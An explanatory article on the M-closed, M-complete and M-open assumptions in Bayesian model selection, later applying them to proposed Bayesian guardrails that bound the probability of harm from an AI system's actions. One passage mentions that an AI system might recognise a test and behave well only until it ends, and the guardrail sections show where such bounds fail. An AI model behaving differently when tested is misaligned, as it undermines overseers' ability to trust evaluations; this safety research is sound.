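# M-closed, M-complete and M-open: three assumptions about whether a Bayesian model class contains the truth

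## Background: models, priors and the process that generated the data

In Bayesian statistics, M-closed, M-complete and M-open describe three ways a set of models, M, can relate to the process that produced the data. In the M-closed case, the true process is one of the models. In the M-complete case, a fuller model can represent the process but is too impractical to use. In the M-open case, the process lies outside the set and nobody can write it down. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced the distinction in 1994.

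Bayesian inference treats probability as a measure of how strongly somebody believes something, and it prescribes how that belief should change when evidence arrives. Thomas Bayes's theorem was published after his death, in the 18th century, and Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, recount how Pierre Simon Laplace then extended it across the sciences. Assigning probabilities to whole models, and not only to the unknown numbers inside one model, came later. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, traces that idea to papers that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923.

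### Models, and a pump

A model is a hypothesis that assigns a probability to every possible set of observations. "The warning light comes on in 20% of runs, independently in each run" is a model because it fixes the probability of any sequence of warnings and quiet runs. "The pump is old" becomes a model only when somebody adds how often the light comes on in old pumps. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls a model a "theory", which it defines as a probability distribution over observations.

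A small example will serve throughout. A monitor, human or automatic, logs whether a warning light comes on during each run of a pump. Somebody now proposes a new action, such as running the pump in a way nobody has tried, and the monitor must judge how likely the action is to cause harm. Three theories are in play:

| Theory | Light comes on | Action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | in 20% of runs | with probability 0.01 |
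| B | in 50% of runs | with probability 0.3 |
| C | in 30% of runs | with probability 0.6 |

A and B are on the monitor's list. C may or may not be.

The action is new, so the log contains no record of its harm. In Bengio and colleagues' set-up, harm is a yes-or-no variable whose probability depends on the theory, and the data need not include it. The log can therefore bear on the harm only indirectly. When the log favours one theory's warning rate over another's, the favoured theory's harm figure also gets more weight, even though no entry in the log tests that figure.

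The model class is the set of models over which the analyst spreads probability, here A and B and perhaps C. The true process is the distribution that generates the observations, if there is one. Many models contain a parameter, an adjustable number usually written θ. Such a model is a family of distributions, one for each value of θ. For example, "The light comes on with some fixed probability θ, independently in each run" gives one distribution for every θ between 0 and 1. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a family correctly specified if some value of θ gives the distribution the data came from, and misspecified if none does. If the light is more likely to come on when it also came on in the previous run, no value of θ gives the true distribution, so this family is misspecified. Jewson adds that in parametric families like this one, a growing sample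 weakens the influence of poorly chosen starting beliefs but generally does not remove misspecification.

### From prior to posterior

Before looking at the data D, the analyst gives each model Mₖ on the list a prior probability p(Mₖ). These add up to 1. The likelihood p(D | Mₖ) is the probability that the model assigns to the data that in fact arrived. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior probability:

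p(Mₖ | D) = p(D | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(D | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over the models on the list, so a process that is not on the list contributes nothing to it. Dividing by this sum makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

Analysts have long disagreed about how to choose the prior. An analyst with little information may follow John Maynard Keynes's principle of indifference and give every model the same weight. Wrinch and Jeffreys held that simpler laws deserve more weight. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adopts a more precise version of their idea for a proposed AI system, in which the prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the model down. In its simplest form, each extra bit halves the prior.

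If a model has a free parameter, its likelihood depends on θ, and the analyst needs a single number for the model as a whole. That number is the marginal likelihood, the average of the likelihood over the model's own prior for θ:

p(D | Mₖ) = ∫ p(D | θ, Mₖ) p(θ | Mₖ) dθ

Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, stress that the marginal likelihood integrates over θ rather than using the best-fitting value. They also point out that the result is a forecast, the probability that someone could have assigned to the observed data before seeing any of it. A model that spreads its prior over many values of θ gets a lower marginal likelihood, because most of those values predict the data poorly.

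Widening a parameter's prior can greatly lower a model's posterior probability even when it makes no practical difference to the parameter's estimate. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter whose estimate will probably lie between −1 and 1, and whose prior is normal, centred on 0 with a scale of 10. This prior is essentially flat over that range. With a scale of 100 or 1,000 it would still be flat and the estimate would hardly move, but the model's posterior probability would fall by a factor of roughly 10 or 100, respectively. This problem does not affect A and B in the pump example, because they have no free parameters.

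### Predicting by averaging

To forecast a new observation y from one model with a parameter, the analyst averages the forecasts for every θ, weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | D) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

A case that Sosa and colleagues work through illustrates the formula. Measurements scatter around an unknown mean with variance 1, and the prior for the mean is normal. If the prior variance is also 1, then after nine measurements the posterior variance of the mean is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the variance of the forecast for the tenth measurement is 1.1. Of this, 1 comes from the scatter in the measurements and 0.1 from the analyst's remaining uncertainty about the mean. More data shrink the 0.1 towards zero but do not reduce the 1.

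Bayesian model averaging (BMA) applies the same recipe one level up, to the models themselves. For any quantity Δ that has the same meaning in every model,

p(Δ | D) = Σₖ p(Δ | Mₖ, D) p(Mₖ | D)

so each model makes its own forecast and its posterior probability sets its weight. The alternative is model selection, in which the analyst keeps the most probable model and drops the others. Suppose the monitor has A and B on the list, gives them equal priors and has not yet opened the log. Averaging puts the probability of harm at 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.155. Neither theory contains that number. It expresses the monitor's ignorance about which of them is right, and selection would have replaced it with 0.01 or 0.3 on the toss of a coin.

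Some proposals would have an AI system estimate harm by this kind of averaging. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends such averaging as a protection against overconfidence when several explanations fit the data equally well. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior and using its harm estimates to screen proposed actions.

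### Scoring a forecast

We can rank models by their posterior weights or by how well they forecast, and the two methods are closely connected.

The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. All logarithms here are natural. If the light comes on, A scores log 0.2 = −1.61 and B scores log 0.5 = −0.69. If it stays off, A scores −0.22 and B again scores −0.69. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who gave probability zero to something that happens scores minus infinity.

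Statisticians favour this score because it is both proper and local. It is proper because forecasters get the best score on average by stating the distribution they believe. It is local because it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Yao and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, it is the only proper score that is local.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average loss in log score from forecasting with a distribution q when another distribution p generates the data:

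KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

KL divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If A generates the warnings, forecasting with B loses 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5), about 0.193 per run. If B generates them, forecasting with A loses about 0.223. The loss depends on which distribution is the true one, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

The KL divergence also determines how fast evidence accumulates. Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider independent observations generated by one theory on the list. Each observation raises the logarithm of that theory's posterior odds against a rival by, on average, the KL divergence from that theory to the rival. Theories that make nearly the same forecasts therefore take many observations to tell apart, even if they differ enormously about something not recorded in the data.

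### The log, and odds of 224 to 1

The monitor's log shows 30 warnings in 100 runs. An analyst can compare two models of such data by dividing one model's posterior probability by the other's. The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels, which leaves Kass and Raftery's "posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds". The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two models' marginal likelihoods, or simply of their likelihoods when neither model has a free parameter.

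Under A, any particular sequence of 30 warnings and 70 quiet runs has probability 0.2³⁰ × 0.8⁷⁰, or about 1.8 × 10⁻²⁸. Under B it has probability 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹. Both numbers are minute, as they must be for any single sequence among so many, and only their ratio matters:

(0.2/0.5)³⁰ × (0.8/0.5)⁷⁰ = 0.4³⁰ × 1.6⁷⁰ ≈ 224

Each warning multiplies the odds on A by 0.4 and each quiet run multiplies them by 1.6. The quiet runs outweigh the warnings, so equal prior odds become posterior odds of about 224 to 1 in favour of A. A monitor who started at 10 to 1 against A would end at about 22 to 1 in favour.

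This is a lot of evidence by the usual standards. Jeffreys called a Bayes factor above 100 "decisive", and Kass and Raftery call one above 150 "very strong", though they also cite the view that forensic evidence alone should have a Bayes factor of at least 1,000 to be conclusive in a criminal trial.

The Bayes factor can be read as a measure of how much better one model forecast the data than the other did. Over the 100 runs, A's log scores total −63.9 and B's total −69.3, and the difference, 5.41, is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, 224. Kass and Raftery draw attention to this reading because it does not require either model to be true.

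Reading a model's posterior probability as the probability that the model is true requires a further assumption, that one of the models on the list is true. Clyde and George (2004), in *Model Uncertainty*, describe the set-up as a draw in three stages. A model is drawn from the prior, then a parameter value from that model, then the data from the two together. A model's posterior probability is the probability that it was the one drawn at the first stage, where only models on the list can be drawn. As Mattei points out, this makes it the probability that the model is true given the data, the priors, and the assumption that one of the models at hand is true. Mattei quotes a warning from the physicist E. T. Jaynes that probability theory "does not have the creative imagination to invent new hypotheses for us". If none of the models is any good, a posterior probability near 1 only identifies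 the least bad one.

If the monitor now adds C to the list, taking its prior weight equally from A and B, the odds of A against B stay at 224 to 1, because the calculation uses neither C's warning rate nor its harm figure. The posterior probabilities of A and B change because the denominator of Bayes' rule gains a term for C. *Probability and Statistical Inference* notes that "best model" means only the best of the current set.

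Posterior probabilities can still be useful when the list of models is incomplete. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) doubts that they should count as degrees of belief when no model in the class is plausible as truth, but finds them useful for prediction if they are not taken too seriously. How seriously to take them depends on how the list relates to the true process, which Bayes' rule cannot determine because it only compares the listed models with one another. If the true process is A or B, odds of 224 to 1 are strong grounds for believing A. If it is C, or something nobody has thought of, the odds show only that A forecast the warning light better than B, though both models are wrong, and the monitor still needs a reason to believe A's figure of 0.01 for the harm.

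## The three framings defined, and how later authors changed them

An analyst can take three positions on how A and B relate to whatever drives the warning light. Bernardo and Smith described them in chapter 6 of their textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994). Later statisticians kept the names but changed the meanings, so a result about "M-open" problems in one paper may not apply to "M-open" problems in another.

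### What Bernardo and Smith defined

Bernardo and Smith defined the three views by what the analyst believes, and Gutiérrez-Peña (2022), in *Model selection as point estimation*, closely restates their definitions. In the M-closed view, the analyst believes that one of the listed models is true. In the M-completed view, which most later authors call "M-complete", the analyst has an "actual belief model", written Mₜ, which is separate from the list. The listed models are only alternatives to compare, and the analyst judges them in light of Mₜ. In the M-open view, the listed models are also only alternatives to compare, but the analyst has no Mₜ, "perhaps because we lack the time or competence to provide it".

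Suppose three people read the pump's log. An operator believes that the light follows either A or B, which is the M-closed view. An engineer trusts a detailed simulation of the seals and bearings, but it takes a day to produce one forecast, so she uses A and B as quick substitutes. This is the M-completed view. An inspector believes neither theory and has not written down a better one, which is the M-open view. All three calculate the same ratio of 224 to 1.

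Bernardo and Smith held that assigning probabilities to the listed models does not make sense outside the M-closed view. The engineer is sure that neither A nor B is true, so both priors would have to be 0, and they would not add up to 1. Clyde and Iversen (2013), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in the M-Open Framework*, respond by treating models as possible actions instead of unknown states of nature. On their approach, an inspector can use A as a forecasting tool without making any guess about how the pump works.

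What counts as a belief model? Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, require it to be rich enough to describe the analyst's knowledge and main uncertainties, and to have survived criticism without showing serious faults. They write it M*, and use it to calculate the score that a candidate Mₖ can expect on future data ỹ:

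ū(Mₖ) = ∫ u(Mₖ, ỹ) p(ỹ | D, M*) dỹ

Here u is the score, for example the log score. The three views differ in where p(ỹ | D, M*) comes from. In the M-closed view with a list of models, it is the Bayesian model average over the list. In the M-completed view, it comes from the separate belief model. In the M-open view, the analyst has no such distribution and uses the observed data in place of future data.

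Vehtari and Ojanen also give a different reason for taking the M-open view. Their analyst is strongly convinced that any belief model would describe future data badly and so avoids writing one, whereas Bernardo and Smith's analyst may simply lack the time or skill to write one.

### From the analyst's belief to the true process

A larger change came when authors began to treat the belief model as the true model. Kaplan (2021), in *On the Quantification of Model Uncertainty*, finds no consensus on what "belief model" and "true model" mean. In Kaplan's reading, Bernardo and Smith seem to describe the belief model as the true one, as their label Mₜ suggests, and Clyde and Iversen seem to use the terms interchangeably. Vehtari and Ojanen distinguish the two. For them, a belief model results from learning from data under uncertainty, whereas a true model is one that a theorist postulates to study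 how methods behave. The engineer's simulation is a belief model in this sense even if it is wrong about the pump.

Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, define the classes by the properties of the data generator. A problem is M-closed if the true model is on the list of candidate models, or close enough to one of them that the misspecification error is negligible compared with the other errors. It is M-complete if a true model exists that people can imagine but cannot write down, because it is too complicated or they do not know its parts. It is M-open if the generator has no true model. Their example is the collected works of Shakespeare, taken as a sequence of letters. The sequence had a generator, but they think it makes no sense to model how Shakespeare produced it, even though someone could use the first n letters to predict the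 next one better than by guessing. They think the same of the sequence of bases in a chromosome and of a consumer's purchases over time.

On this account, M-complete problems vary in difficulty. If someone finds a good enough approximation to the true model, the problem becomes "effectively M-closed". At the other extreme, the true model is so hard to approximate that its existence does not help with forecasting.

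Le and Clarke (2017), in *A Bayes Interpretation of Stacking for M-Complete and M-Open Settings*, make the same distinction and explain why. As they read Bernardo and Smith, a true model exists in both settings, but in M-complete problems people can conceive of it without being able to write it down or use it directly, while in M-open problems they cannot specify it at all. A problem could easily fit both descriptions, so Le and Clarke reserve "M-open" for problems in which nobody can even conceive of a true model. This ensures that the two classes do not overlap.

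Le and Clarke's change reclassifies a common kind of analyst. Suppose the inspector is sure that a definite physical process drives the warning light and can roughly picture it, but cannot write a model of it. Under Bernardo and Smith's definitions, the inspector takes the M-open view because he has no belief model, whereas Le and Clarke would classify the problem as M-complete.

Yao and colleagues credit their definitions to Bernardo and Smith, to a 1999 paper by Key, Pericchi and Smith, and to Clyde and Iversen. They define M-closed as the case where the true model is on the list, and do not mention whether anyone believes that it is. In their M-complete case, the true model exists off the list, and researchers use the listed models because these are easier to compute with or to explain. In their M-open case, researchers know that the true model is off the list but cannot give its explicit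 form, for reasons that include difficulty, lack of time or expertise, and computational intractability. Because the M-complete and M-open definitions both refer to computational difficulty, a complete simulation of the pump that required too much computation to run would seem to fit either one.

Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024) note in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* that the definitions of M-complete and M-open are "not entirely agreed upon", though they regard the alternatives as very similar. They use Le and Clarke's definitions. They want to prove how methods for combining models behave as the sample grows when the truth is not among the candidates. Such a proof needs a process that generates the sample, so they assume the M-complete case. In one of their proofs, the outcome depends on infinitely many variables. A theorist can reason about such a process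 but could not realistically list it as a candidate. This is a practical argument for Le and Clarke's distinction, which separates problems where theorems about a true process apply from problems with no true process.

### The mixed view

Vehtari and Ojanen warn against applying the categories too strictly, because some methods combine them. Suppose the monitor also records each run's temperature, and the engineer wants to predict the light from it. The engineer may have a belief model for the light at each temperature, but no model of which temperatures will occur. The engineer can then take the M-completed view of the light and the M-open view of the temperatures, reusing the recorded temperatures as a sample of future ones. Vehtari and Ojanen consider this combination natural, since modelling the inputs is usually harder than modelling the outcome given the inputs.

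Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, list a "mixed view" alongside the three framings, for criteria that assess a model partly by its own predictions. Kelter (2020), in *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting*, calls it the M-mixed view and leaves it out because such criteria give biased estimates of how well a model will predict and strongly resemble M-closed or M-completed methods.

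The pump's log illustrates the bias. One of these criteria adds the squared errors of a model's forecasts on the observed data to the variance that the model predicts for new data, and selects the model with the lowest total. If a warning counts as 1 and a quiet run as 0, over the 100 runs A gets 22 + 16 = 38 and C gets 21 + 21 = 42. C has the smaller errors, and its warning rate of 30% matches the log exactly. The criterion still selects A, because it calculates the variance of new data under A as if A were true, and A predicts less variable data.

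Since the mixed view combines the other three, it does not need a separate criterion of its own. The main definitions compare as follows.

| Authors | M-closed when | What separates M-complete from M-open | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernardo and Smith | the analyst believes a listed model is true | whether the analyst has a separate belief model | analysts can differ over one problem; models get probabilities only in M-closed |
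| Vehtari and Ojanen | the analyst believes a listed model is true, or puts a prior on a suitable space of functions | whether the analyst is willing to rely on a belief model for future data | one analysis can combine views |
| Clarke and colleagues | the true model is on the list, or negligibly far from it | whether the generator has a true model that people can imagine | a good approximation can turn M-complete into M-closed |
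| Le and Clarke | the true model can be written down and is on the list | whether anyone can conceive of a true model | the classes never overlap; M-open rules out appeals to a true model |
| Yao and colleagues | the true model is on the list, whatever anyone believes | whether anyone can give the true model's explicit form | a true model exists in all three cases |

### Four hard cases

These definitions mostly agree on ordinary problems, but they give different answers when the belief model is unusually flexible, the prior almost excludes the truth, the analyst doubts that there is a truth, or analysts disagree.

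**A flexible belief model.** Suppose the engineer replaces the simulation with a nonparametric model, one flexible enough to fit almost any process. A common choice is the Dirichlet process, a prior over whole distributions. The engineer supplies a guess F₀ and a weight a₀ for it. After n observations with observed frequencies F̂, the forecast is

Fₙ = (a₀F₀ + nF̂) / (a₀ + n)

If the engineer guesses that the light comes on in half of all runs and gives this guess the weight of 20 runs, the forecast after updating on the log is (20 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.3)/120, or one third.

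Vehtari and Ojanen allow a nonparametric model to count as M-closed if its prior covers everything the analyst thinks possible. Gutiérrez-Peña uses the Dirichlet process in the M-completed view as a standard for judging simpler models. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, also puts nonparametric reference models under M-complete. He doubts that any belief model, however flexible, reflects the truth outside special situations such as computer simulations. These positions are compatible if the label depends on whether the flexible model is itself the model class or is outside it.

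They are harder to reconcile when a₀ = 0, the value Gutiérrez-Peña uses. The forecast then equals the observed frequencies, so the belief model contains only the data, which is hard to distinguish from having no belief model. Judging a candidate by this belief model amounts to averaging the candidate's log score over the observed data. Vehtari and Ojanen report the same calculation, from an earlier paper by Gutiérrez-Peña and Walker, as an M-open method.

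Suppose C is true and on the list, but has a prior of one in a million, while A and B share the rest equally. The operator believes that one of the three is true, so this is M-closed for Bernardo and Smith. It is also M-closed for Clarke and colleagues and for Yao and colleagues, because the truth is on the list. In Yao's later article, the M-closed view also requires a prior that reflects how the parameter is distributed in the population, which is a stronger condition than convergence to the truth in the long run.

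In this example the poor prior delays learning. If warnings keep arriving in 30% of runs, C needs about 470 runs to become as probable as A. With a prior of exactly zero, it never would. The label would still be M-closed on either kind of definition, because the operator would believe that A or B is true and the true model would still be on the list. Neither definition requires a positive prior on the truth, which is necessary for learning. For a continuous parameter, where each single value has probability zero, the corresponding requirement is positive probability in every neighbourhood of the true value.

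Some Bayesians think that probabilities describe a person's uncertainty and that the pump has no true distribution. They cannot literally believe that A or B is true, so they cannot take the M-closed view. They can still have a belief model, since Vehtari and Ojanen point out that using one does not require the thing being modelled to be random. Piironen and Vehtari describe the M-completed view as abandoning the idea of a true model, and Kelter agrees that the analyst need not believe the reference model to be true.

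Le and Clarke would call the same problem M-open if nobody can conceive of a true model, however good the belief model is. The problem fits none of Yao and colleagues' definitions, since their M-complete and M-open cases both assume that a true model exists but is missing from the list. This disagreement is substantive, and Bernardo and Smith's version handles the case best, because an engineer with a well-tested simulation can use it to judge A and B despite philosophical doubts about true distributions.

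The operator and the engineer have the same list and the same log. Under Bernardo and Smith's definitions, they take different views, and each view can be classified correctly. Clarke and colleagues hold that the problem itself belongs to one class, so at least one of the two must be mistaken about which class it is. Yao and colleagues' definitions fall between these positions. Their M-closed case depends only on the list and the truth, but their M-open case requires that "we know" the truth is off the list, and the operator and the engineer know different things.

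In 2012 Clyde published an example as M-open, but Clarke and colleagues suggest that it is really a very complex M-complete problem. Both sides can be right if the labels describe beliefs, but not if they describe the process that generated the data. In that case, it is hard to say what observation would show which side is wrong.

### Framing and misspecification

A framing is a position that an analyst takes, whereas misspecification depends on how the model class relates to the world, whatever anyone believes. Vehtari and Ojanen call the true model realizable when the class is correctly specified and unrealizable when it is misspecified.

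The two can combine in any way. If the light follows C, the class containing only A and B is misspecified, and the operator's M-closed view is false. If the light follows A, the class is correctly specified, and the inspector's M-open view was too pessimistic. Switching to the M-open view does not repair a misspecified class, though it may lead the analyst to use the class more carefully.

An analyst can also adopt a framing without believing it. Vehtari and Ojanen think the M-closed view is literally appropriate only in rare cases, such as a computer simulation that generates its data from one of the candidate models. They still find it often "not too unreasonable" to proceed as if one believed it, because Bayesian model averaging has a good record of prediction. Kaplan likewise lets analysts adopt the M-closed framework if they are comfortable assigning priors to the models. The argument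 from predictive record works for the warning light, because each new run tests the forecasts. It gives much less support to the averaged probability of harm from an untried action, because the monitor has no record of success or failure there.

From here on, the three names stand for assumptions that an analyst makes. M-closed still means that the true process is in the class. M-complete means that the class leaves out, as impractical to use, either a fuller model that the analyst believes or a true process that the analyst can only conceive of. M-open means either that the true process is outside the class and nobody can specify it or, in Le and Clarke's stricter case, that there is no true process to conceive of. "Realizable" and "misspecified" describe whether the true process is in fact in the class, so an analyst who assumes M-closed is assuming realizability and can be wrong.

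## M-closed: what follows when the truth is in the class

If the operator is right that the warning light follows either A or B, the odds that A is the true theory are 224 to 1. Under the same assumption, averaging over the theories gives the best forecasts on average, and with enough independent data the posterior settles on the true theory. Researchers have used convergence results like this to bound the harm an AI system might cause.

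### Best on average over the prior

If the monitor must forecast the first run with equal priors on A and B, Bayesian model averaging gives a 35% chance of a warning. The table compares the expected log score of that forecast with the scores from using A or B alone.

| Forecast | If A is true | If B is true | Average over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone (20%) | −0.500 | −0.916 | −0.708 |
| B alone (50%) | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
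| Averaged (35%) | −0.555 | −0.740 | −0.647 |

The averaged forecast is never best in the middle two columns, but it is best in the last one, and would be for any numbers. If a draw from the prior decides which theory is true, the averaged forecast is exactly the distribution of the next observation, so no other forecast can have a better expected score under a proper scoring rule. Using A alone scores worse on average by the KL divergence from the averaged forecast to A's, which is 0.061 here.

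Steel (2019) surveys several such results in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*. Averaging minimises the expected squared error of point forecasts. Its intervals are also calibrated, meaning that those with 90% posterior probability contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average. The squared-error result requires the generating model to be among those averaged. The log-score and calibration results require the stronger assumption that the data come from the averaged distribution itself, as they would if the generating model were drawn at random using the analyst's own weights. Critics object that a correctly specified single model would forecast better. Steel quotes the statistician Edward George's reply that this is irrelevant, because an analyst who is uncertain about the model cannot choose the correct one with certainty.

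However, an optimal average can be the wrong forecast to use for harm. Across many pumps, half following A and half following B, the averaged forecast of 0.155 would match the frequency of harm. But on every pump that follows B, the true risk is 0.3, almost twice the forecast. Someone deciding whether to allow an irreversible action may prefer a number that is rarely too low.

### Why the posterior settles on the truth

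With independent data, each observation raises the log odds of the true model over a rival by, on average, the KL divergence between them. This divergence is positive whenever the two models differ, so by the law of large numbers the log odds grow without limit and the rival's posterior probability goes to zero.

If A is true, it gains an average of 0.193 per run over B, so a typical log of 100 runs would give odds of over 200 million to 1 for A. The monitor's log gave only 224 to 1 because it contained 30 warnings, many more than the 20 that A predicts. Chance can keep the odds low like this for a while, but they must eventually rise if A is true.

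With finitely many rivals, this is enough, because if each rival's posterior probability goes to zero, so does their sum. With infinitely many, each rival's probability could go to zero while others were still rising, so the proof needs a stronger theorem. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2024 paper on harm bounds, use one that Joseph Doob published in 1949. By Doob's theorem, if the true theory is drawn from the prior and independent observations are then drawn from that theory, the posterior concentrates on the true theory with probability 1. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives a full proof.

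The theorem describes a truth drawn at random, but the monitor is dealing with one fixed truth. In a countable class, one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the theorem's guarantee extends to each theory with positive prior probability. Each such theory has a positive chance of being drawn, so if the posterior failed to find it, the overall probability of failure would be positive, contradicting the theorem. If a theory with positive prior probability is true, its posterior probability therefore goes to 1, and from some point on it is always the most probable theory.

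The argument assumes that the true theory is in the class and has positive prior probability, that the data are independent, and that the theories are distinct as distributions over observations. If the true theory has prior probability zero, its posterior probability stays at zero, and Bengio and colleagues give an example of this case in which the posterior over theories never converges.

Models with free parameters raise a further difficulty, because a larger model can contain a smaller one as a special case. If the smaller model is true, some setting of the larger one fits just as well, and the two are separated only by the penalty the larger model incurs for spreading its prior over other settings. Steel reports that in linear regression, only some standard priors on the coefficients make the true model's posterior probability tend to 1.

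### Classes too large to number

There are uncountably many warning rates θ between 0 and 1, and each has prior probability zero, so Doob's result for a random truth doesn't guarantee that the posterior will succeed for a particular truth. His theorem allows the posterior to fail on a set of values with total prior probability zero, and the true value might be in that set.

How much this matters depends on the class. Miller recounts an extreme case from the theorem's critics in which the prior puts all its weight on one value. The theorem still holds, but the posterior fails at every other value. With finitely many parameters and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the set of values where the posterior can fail has zero volume, although the theorem cannot be used to tell whether a given value belongs to it. This problem does not arise for the warning rate. If the true rate is 30%,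 the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.046 after 100 runs and 0.0046 after 10,000.

David Freedman showed in 1963 that in models with infinitely many parameters, such as those flexible enough to fit almost any distribution, the posterior can fail to find the truth for a very large set of possible truths, even when the prior looks well chosen. Bengio and colleagues cite this work and a 1986 paper by Persi Diaconis and Freedman when they call it a delicate problem to say which truths the posterior will find. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), such examples convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unfit for frequentist purposes, at least in nonparametric problems.

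Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem avoids this problem. It requires the prior to put positive probability on every KL neighbourhood of the truth, meaning the set of distributions within a given KL divergence of it. It also requires that statistical tests can reliably distinguish the truth from distributions outside its neighbourhood. The posterior then concentrates around that particular truth. Miller's later paper, *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019), explains that this improves on Doob's result because it covers every point that meets the conditions. The truth must still be in the class or arbitrarily close to it.

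The 2024 harm bounds avoid these difficulties by assuming a countable class. This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because every computer program is a finite string of symbols, so the set of all programs is countable.

### The guardrail

The bounds are meant for a guardrail, which checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is too high. Bengio proposed in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024) that such a system should track every plausible hypothesis and reject an action if any of them predicts major harm. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, an action that passes is safe.

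The M-closed results depend on the model class containing the truth. Bengio suggests writing hypotheses as computer programs, with no limit on their size and more prior weight on shorter ones. He is confident that this set includes a correct explanation, "at least one conceivable by a human". But the best explanation a human could conceive may still differ from the process that generates the data.

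Bengio, Cohen, Malkin and others assume without qualification that the true theory is in the class, in a paper whose final version appeared at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well, where one theory is correct but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is harmful, the majority can outvote the correct member. But the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is always at least as high as the correct member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the mathematical problem is to decide which ones to include.

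Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* argues for estimating harm at run time because tests beforehand cover only a few of an astronomical number of situations, and a system might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. A guardrail only has to evaluate the proposed action. The simplest version compares an upper bound on the probability of harm with a fixed threshold. The 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues instead compares the predicted rise in the log-odds of harm, relative to withholding an answer, with a threshold.

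### The bound for independent data

The first bound, Proposition 3.3 of the paper, applies to independent observations. Each theory τ has a posterior probability and gives a probability that the proposed action causes harm, and τ̃ is the theory for which the product of the two is largest. After some finite number N of observations, the true probability of harm is never higher than the probability τ̃ gives.

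Write τ* for the true theory, P for posterior probability and h for probability of harm. The proof is one line:

P(τ*) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ*) h(τ*)

The left inequality holds because, after N observations, the true theory τ* has the highest posterior probability. The right one holds because τ̃ has the largest product of all the theories, including τ*. Dividing by P(τ*) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*). Both inequalities assume that τ* is in the class. The left one uses this assumption to apply Doob's theorem, and the right one uses it to include τ* among the theories compared with τ̃.

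With equal priors on A and B and an empty log, the products are 0.005 and 0.15. B's product is larger, so the bound is 0.3. After the log of 100 runs, the products are about 0.0100 and 0.0013. A's is now larger, so the bound drops to 0.01. The switch happens when the odds on A pass 30 to 1, because B's probability of harm is 30 times A's.

Nobody knows N, however. It depends on the theories, the prior and the random outcomes of the runs, and the proposition gives no way to calculate it. Suppose B is true and the light happens to stay off in the first eight runs, which has a probability of 1 in 256. The odds on A reach 43 to 1, and the bound falls to 0.01 while the true risk is 0.3. Later runs will almost certainly correct the mistake, but the monitor cannot detect that it is still in the unsafe period.

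The requirement that theories be distinct also matters more for harm than for ordinary forecasting. Let A′ be a theory with the same 20% warning rate as A but a 0.9 probability of harm from the new action. Suppose the class contains only A, with prior 0.99, and A′, with prior 0.01, and A′ is true. Both theories assign the same probability to any log of warnings, so the posterior stays equal to the prior however long the log becomes. A's product remains 0.0099 and A′'s remains 0.009, and the rule keeps returning a bound of 0.01.

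### When observations depend on one another

An AI agent's actions affect what it later observes, and its policy changes as it learns. The paper's remaining results therefore do not assume that observations are independent. In these results, a theory is a distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and theories no longer have to be distinct.

Even when the class contains the true theory, the posterior may never converge to it. Bengio and colleagues construct an example with two theories that differ only about the first observation. The true theory gives the outcome "1" a probability of 5%, and its rival gives it 100%. If the first observation is a 1, the odds shift toward the rival by a factor of 20, and no later observation can shift them back.

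The paper instead proves a lower bound on the posterior probability of the truth (Proposition 4.2). With probability at least 1 − δ, this posterior never falls below δ times the truth's prior probability. If the prior is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.025. The example with two theories shows that the bound cannot in general be raised. With a prior of 0.01 on the truth and the same δ, the bound is 0.0005, and a first observation with exactly a 5% chance leaves the posterior at 0.000505.

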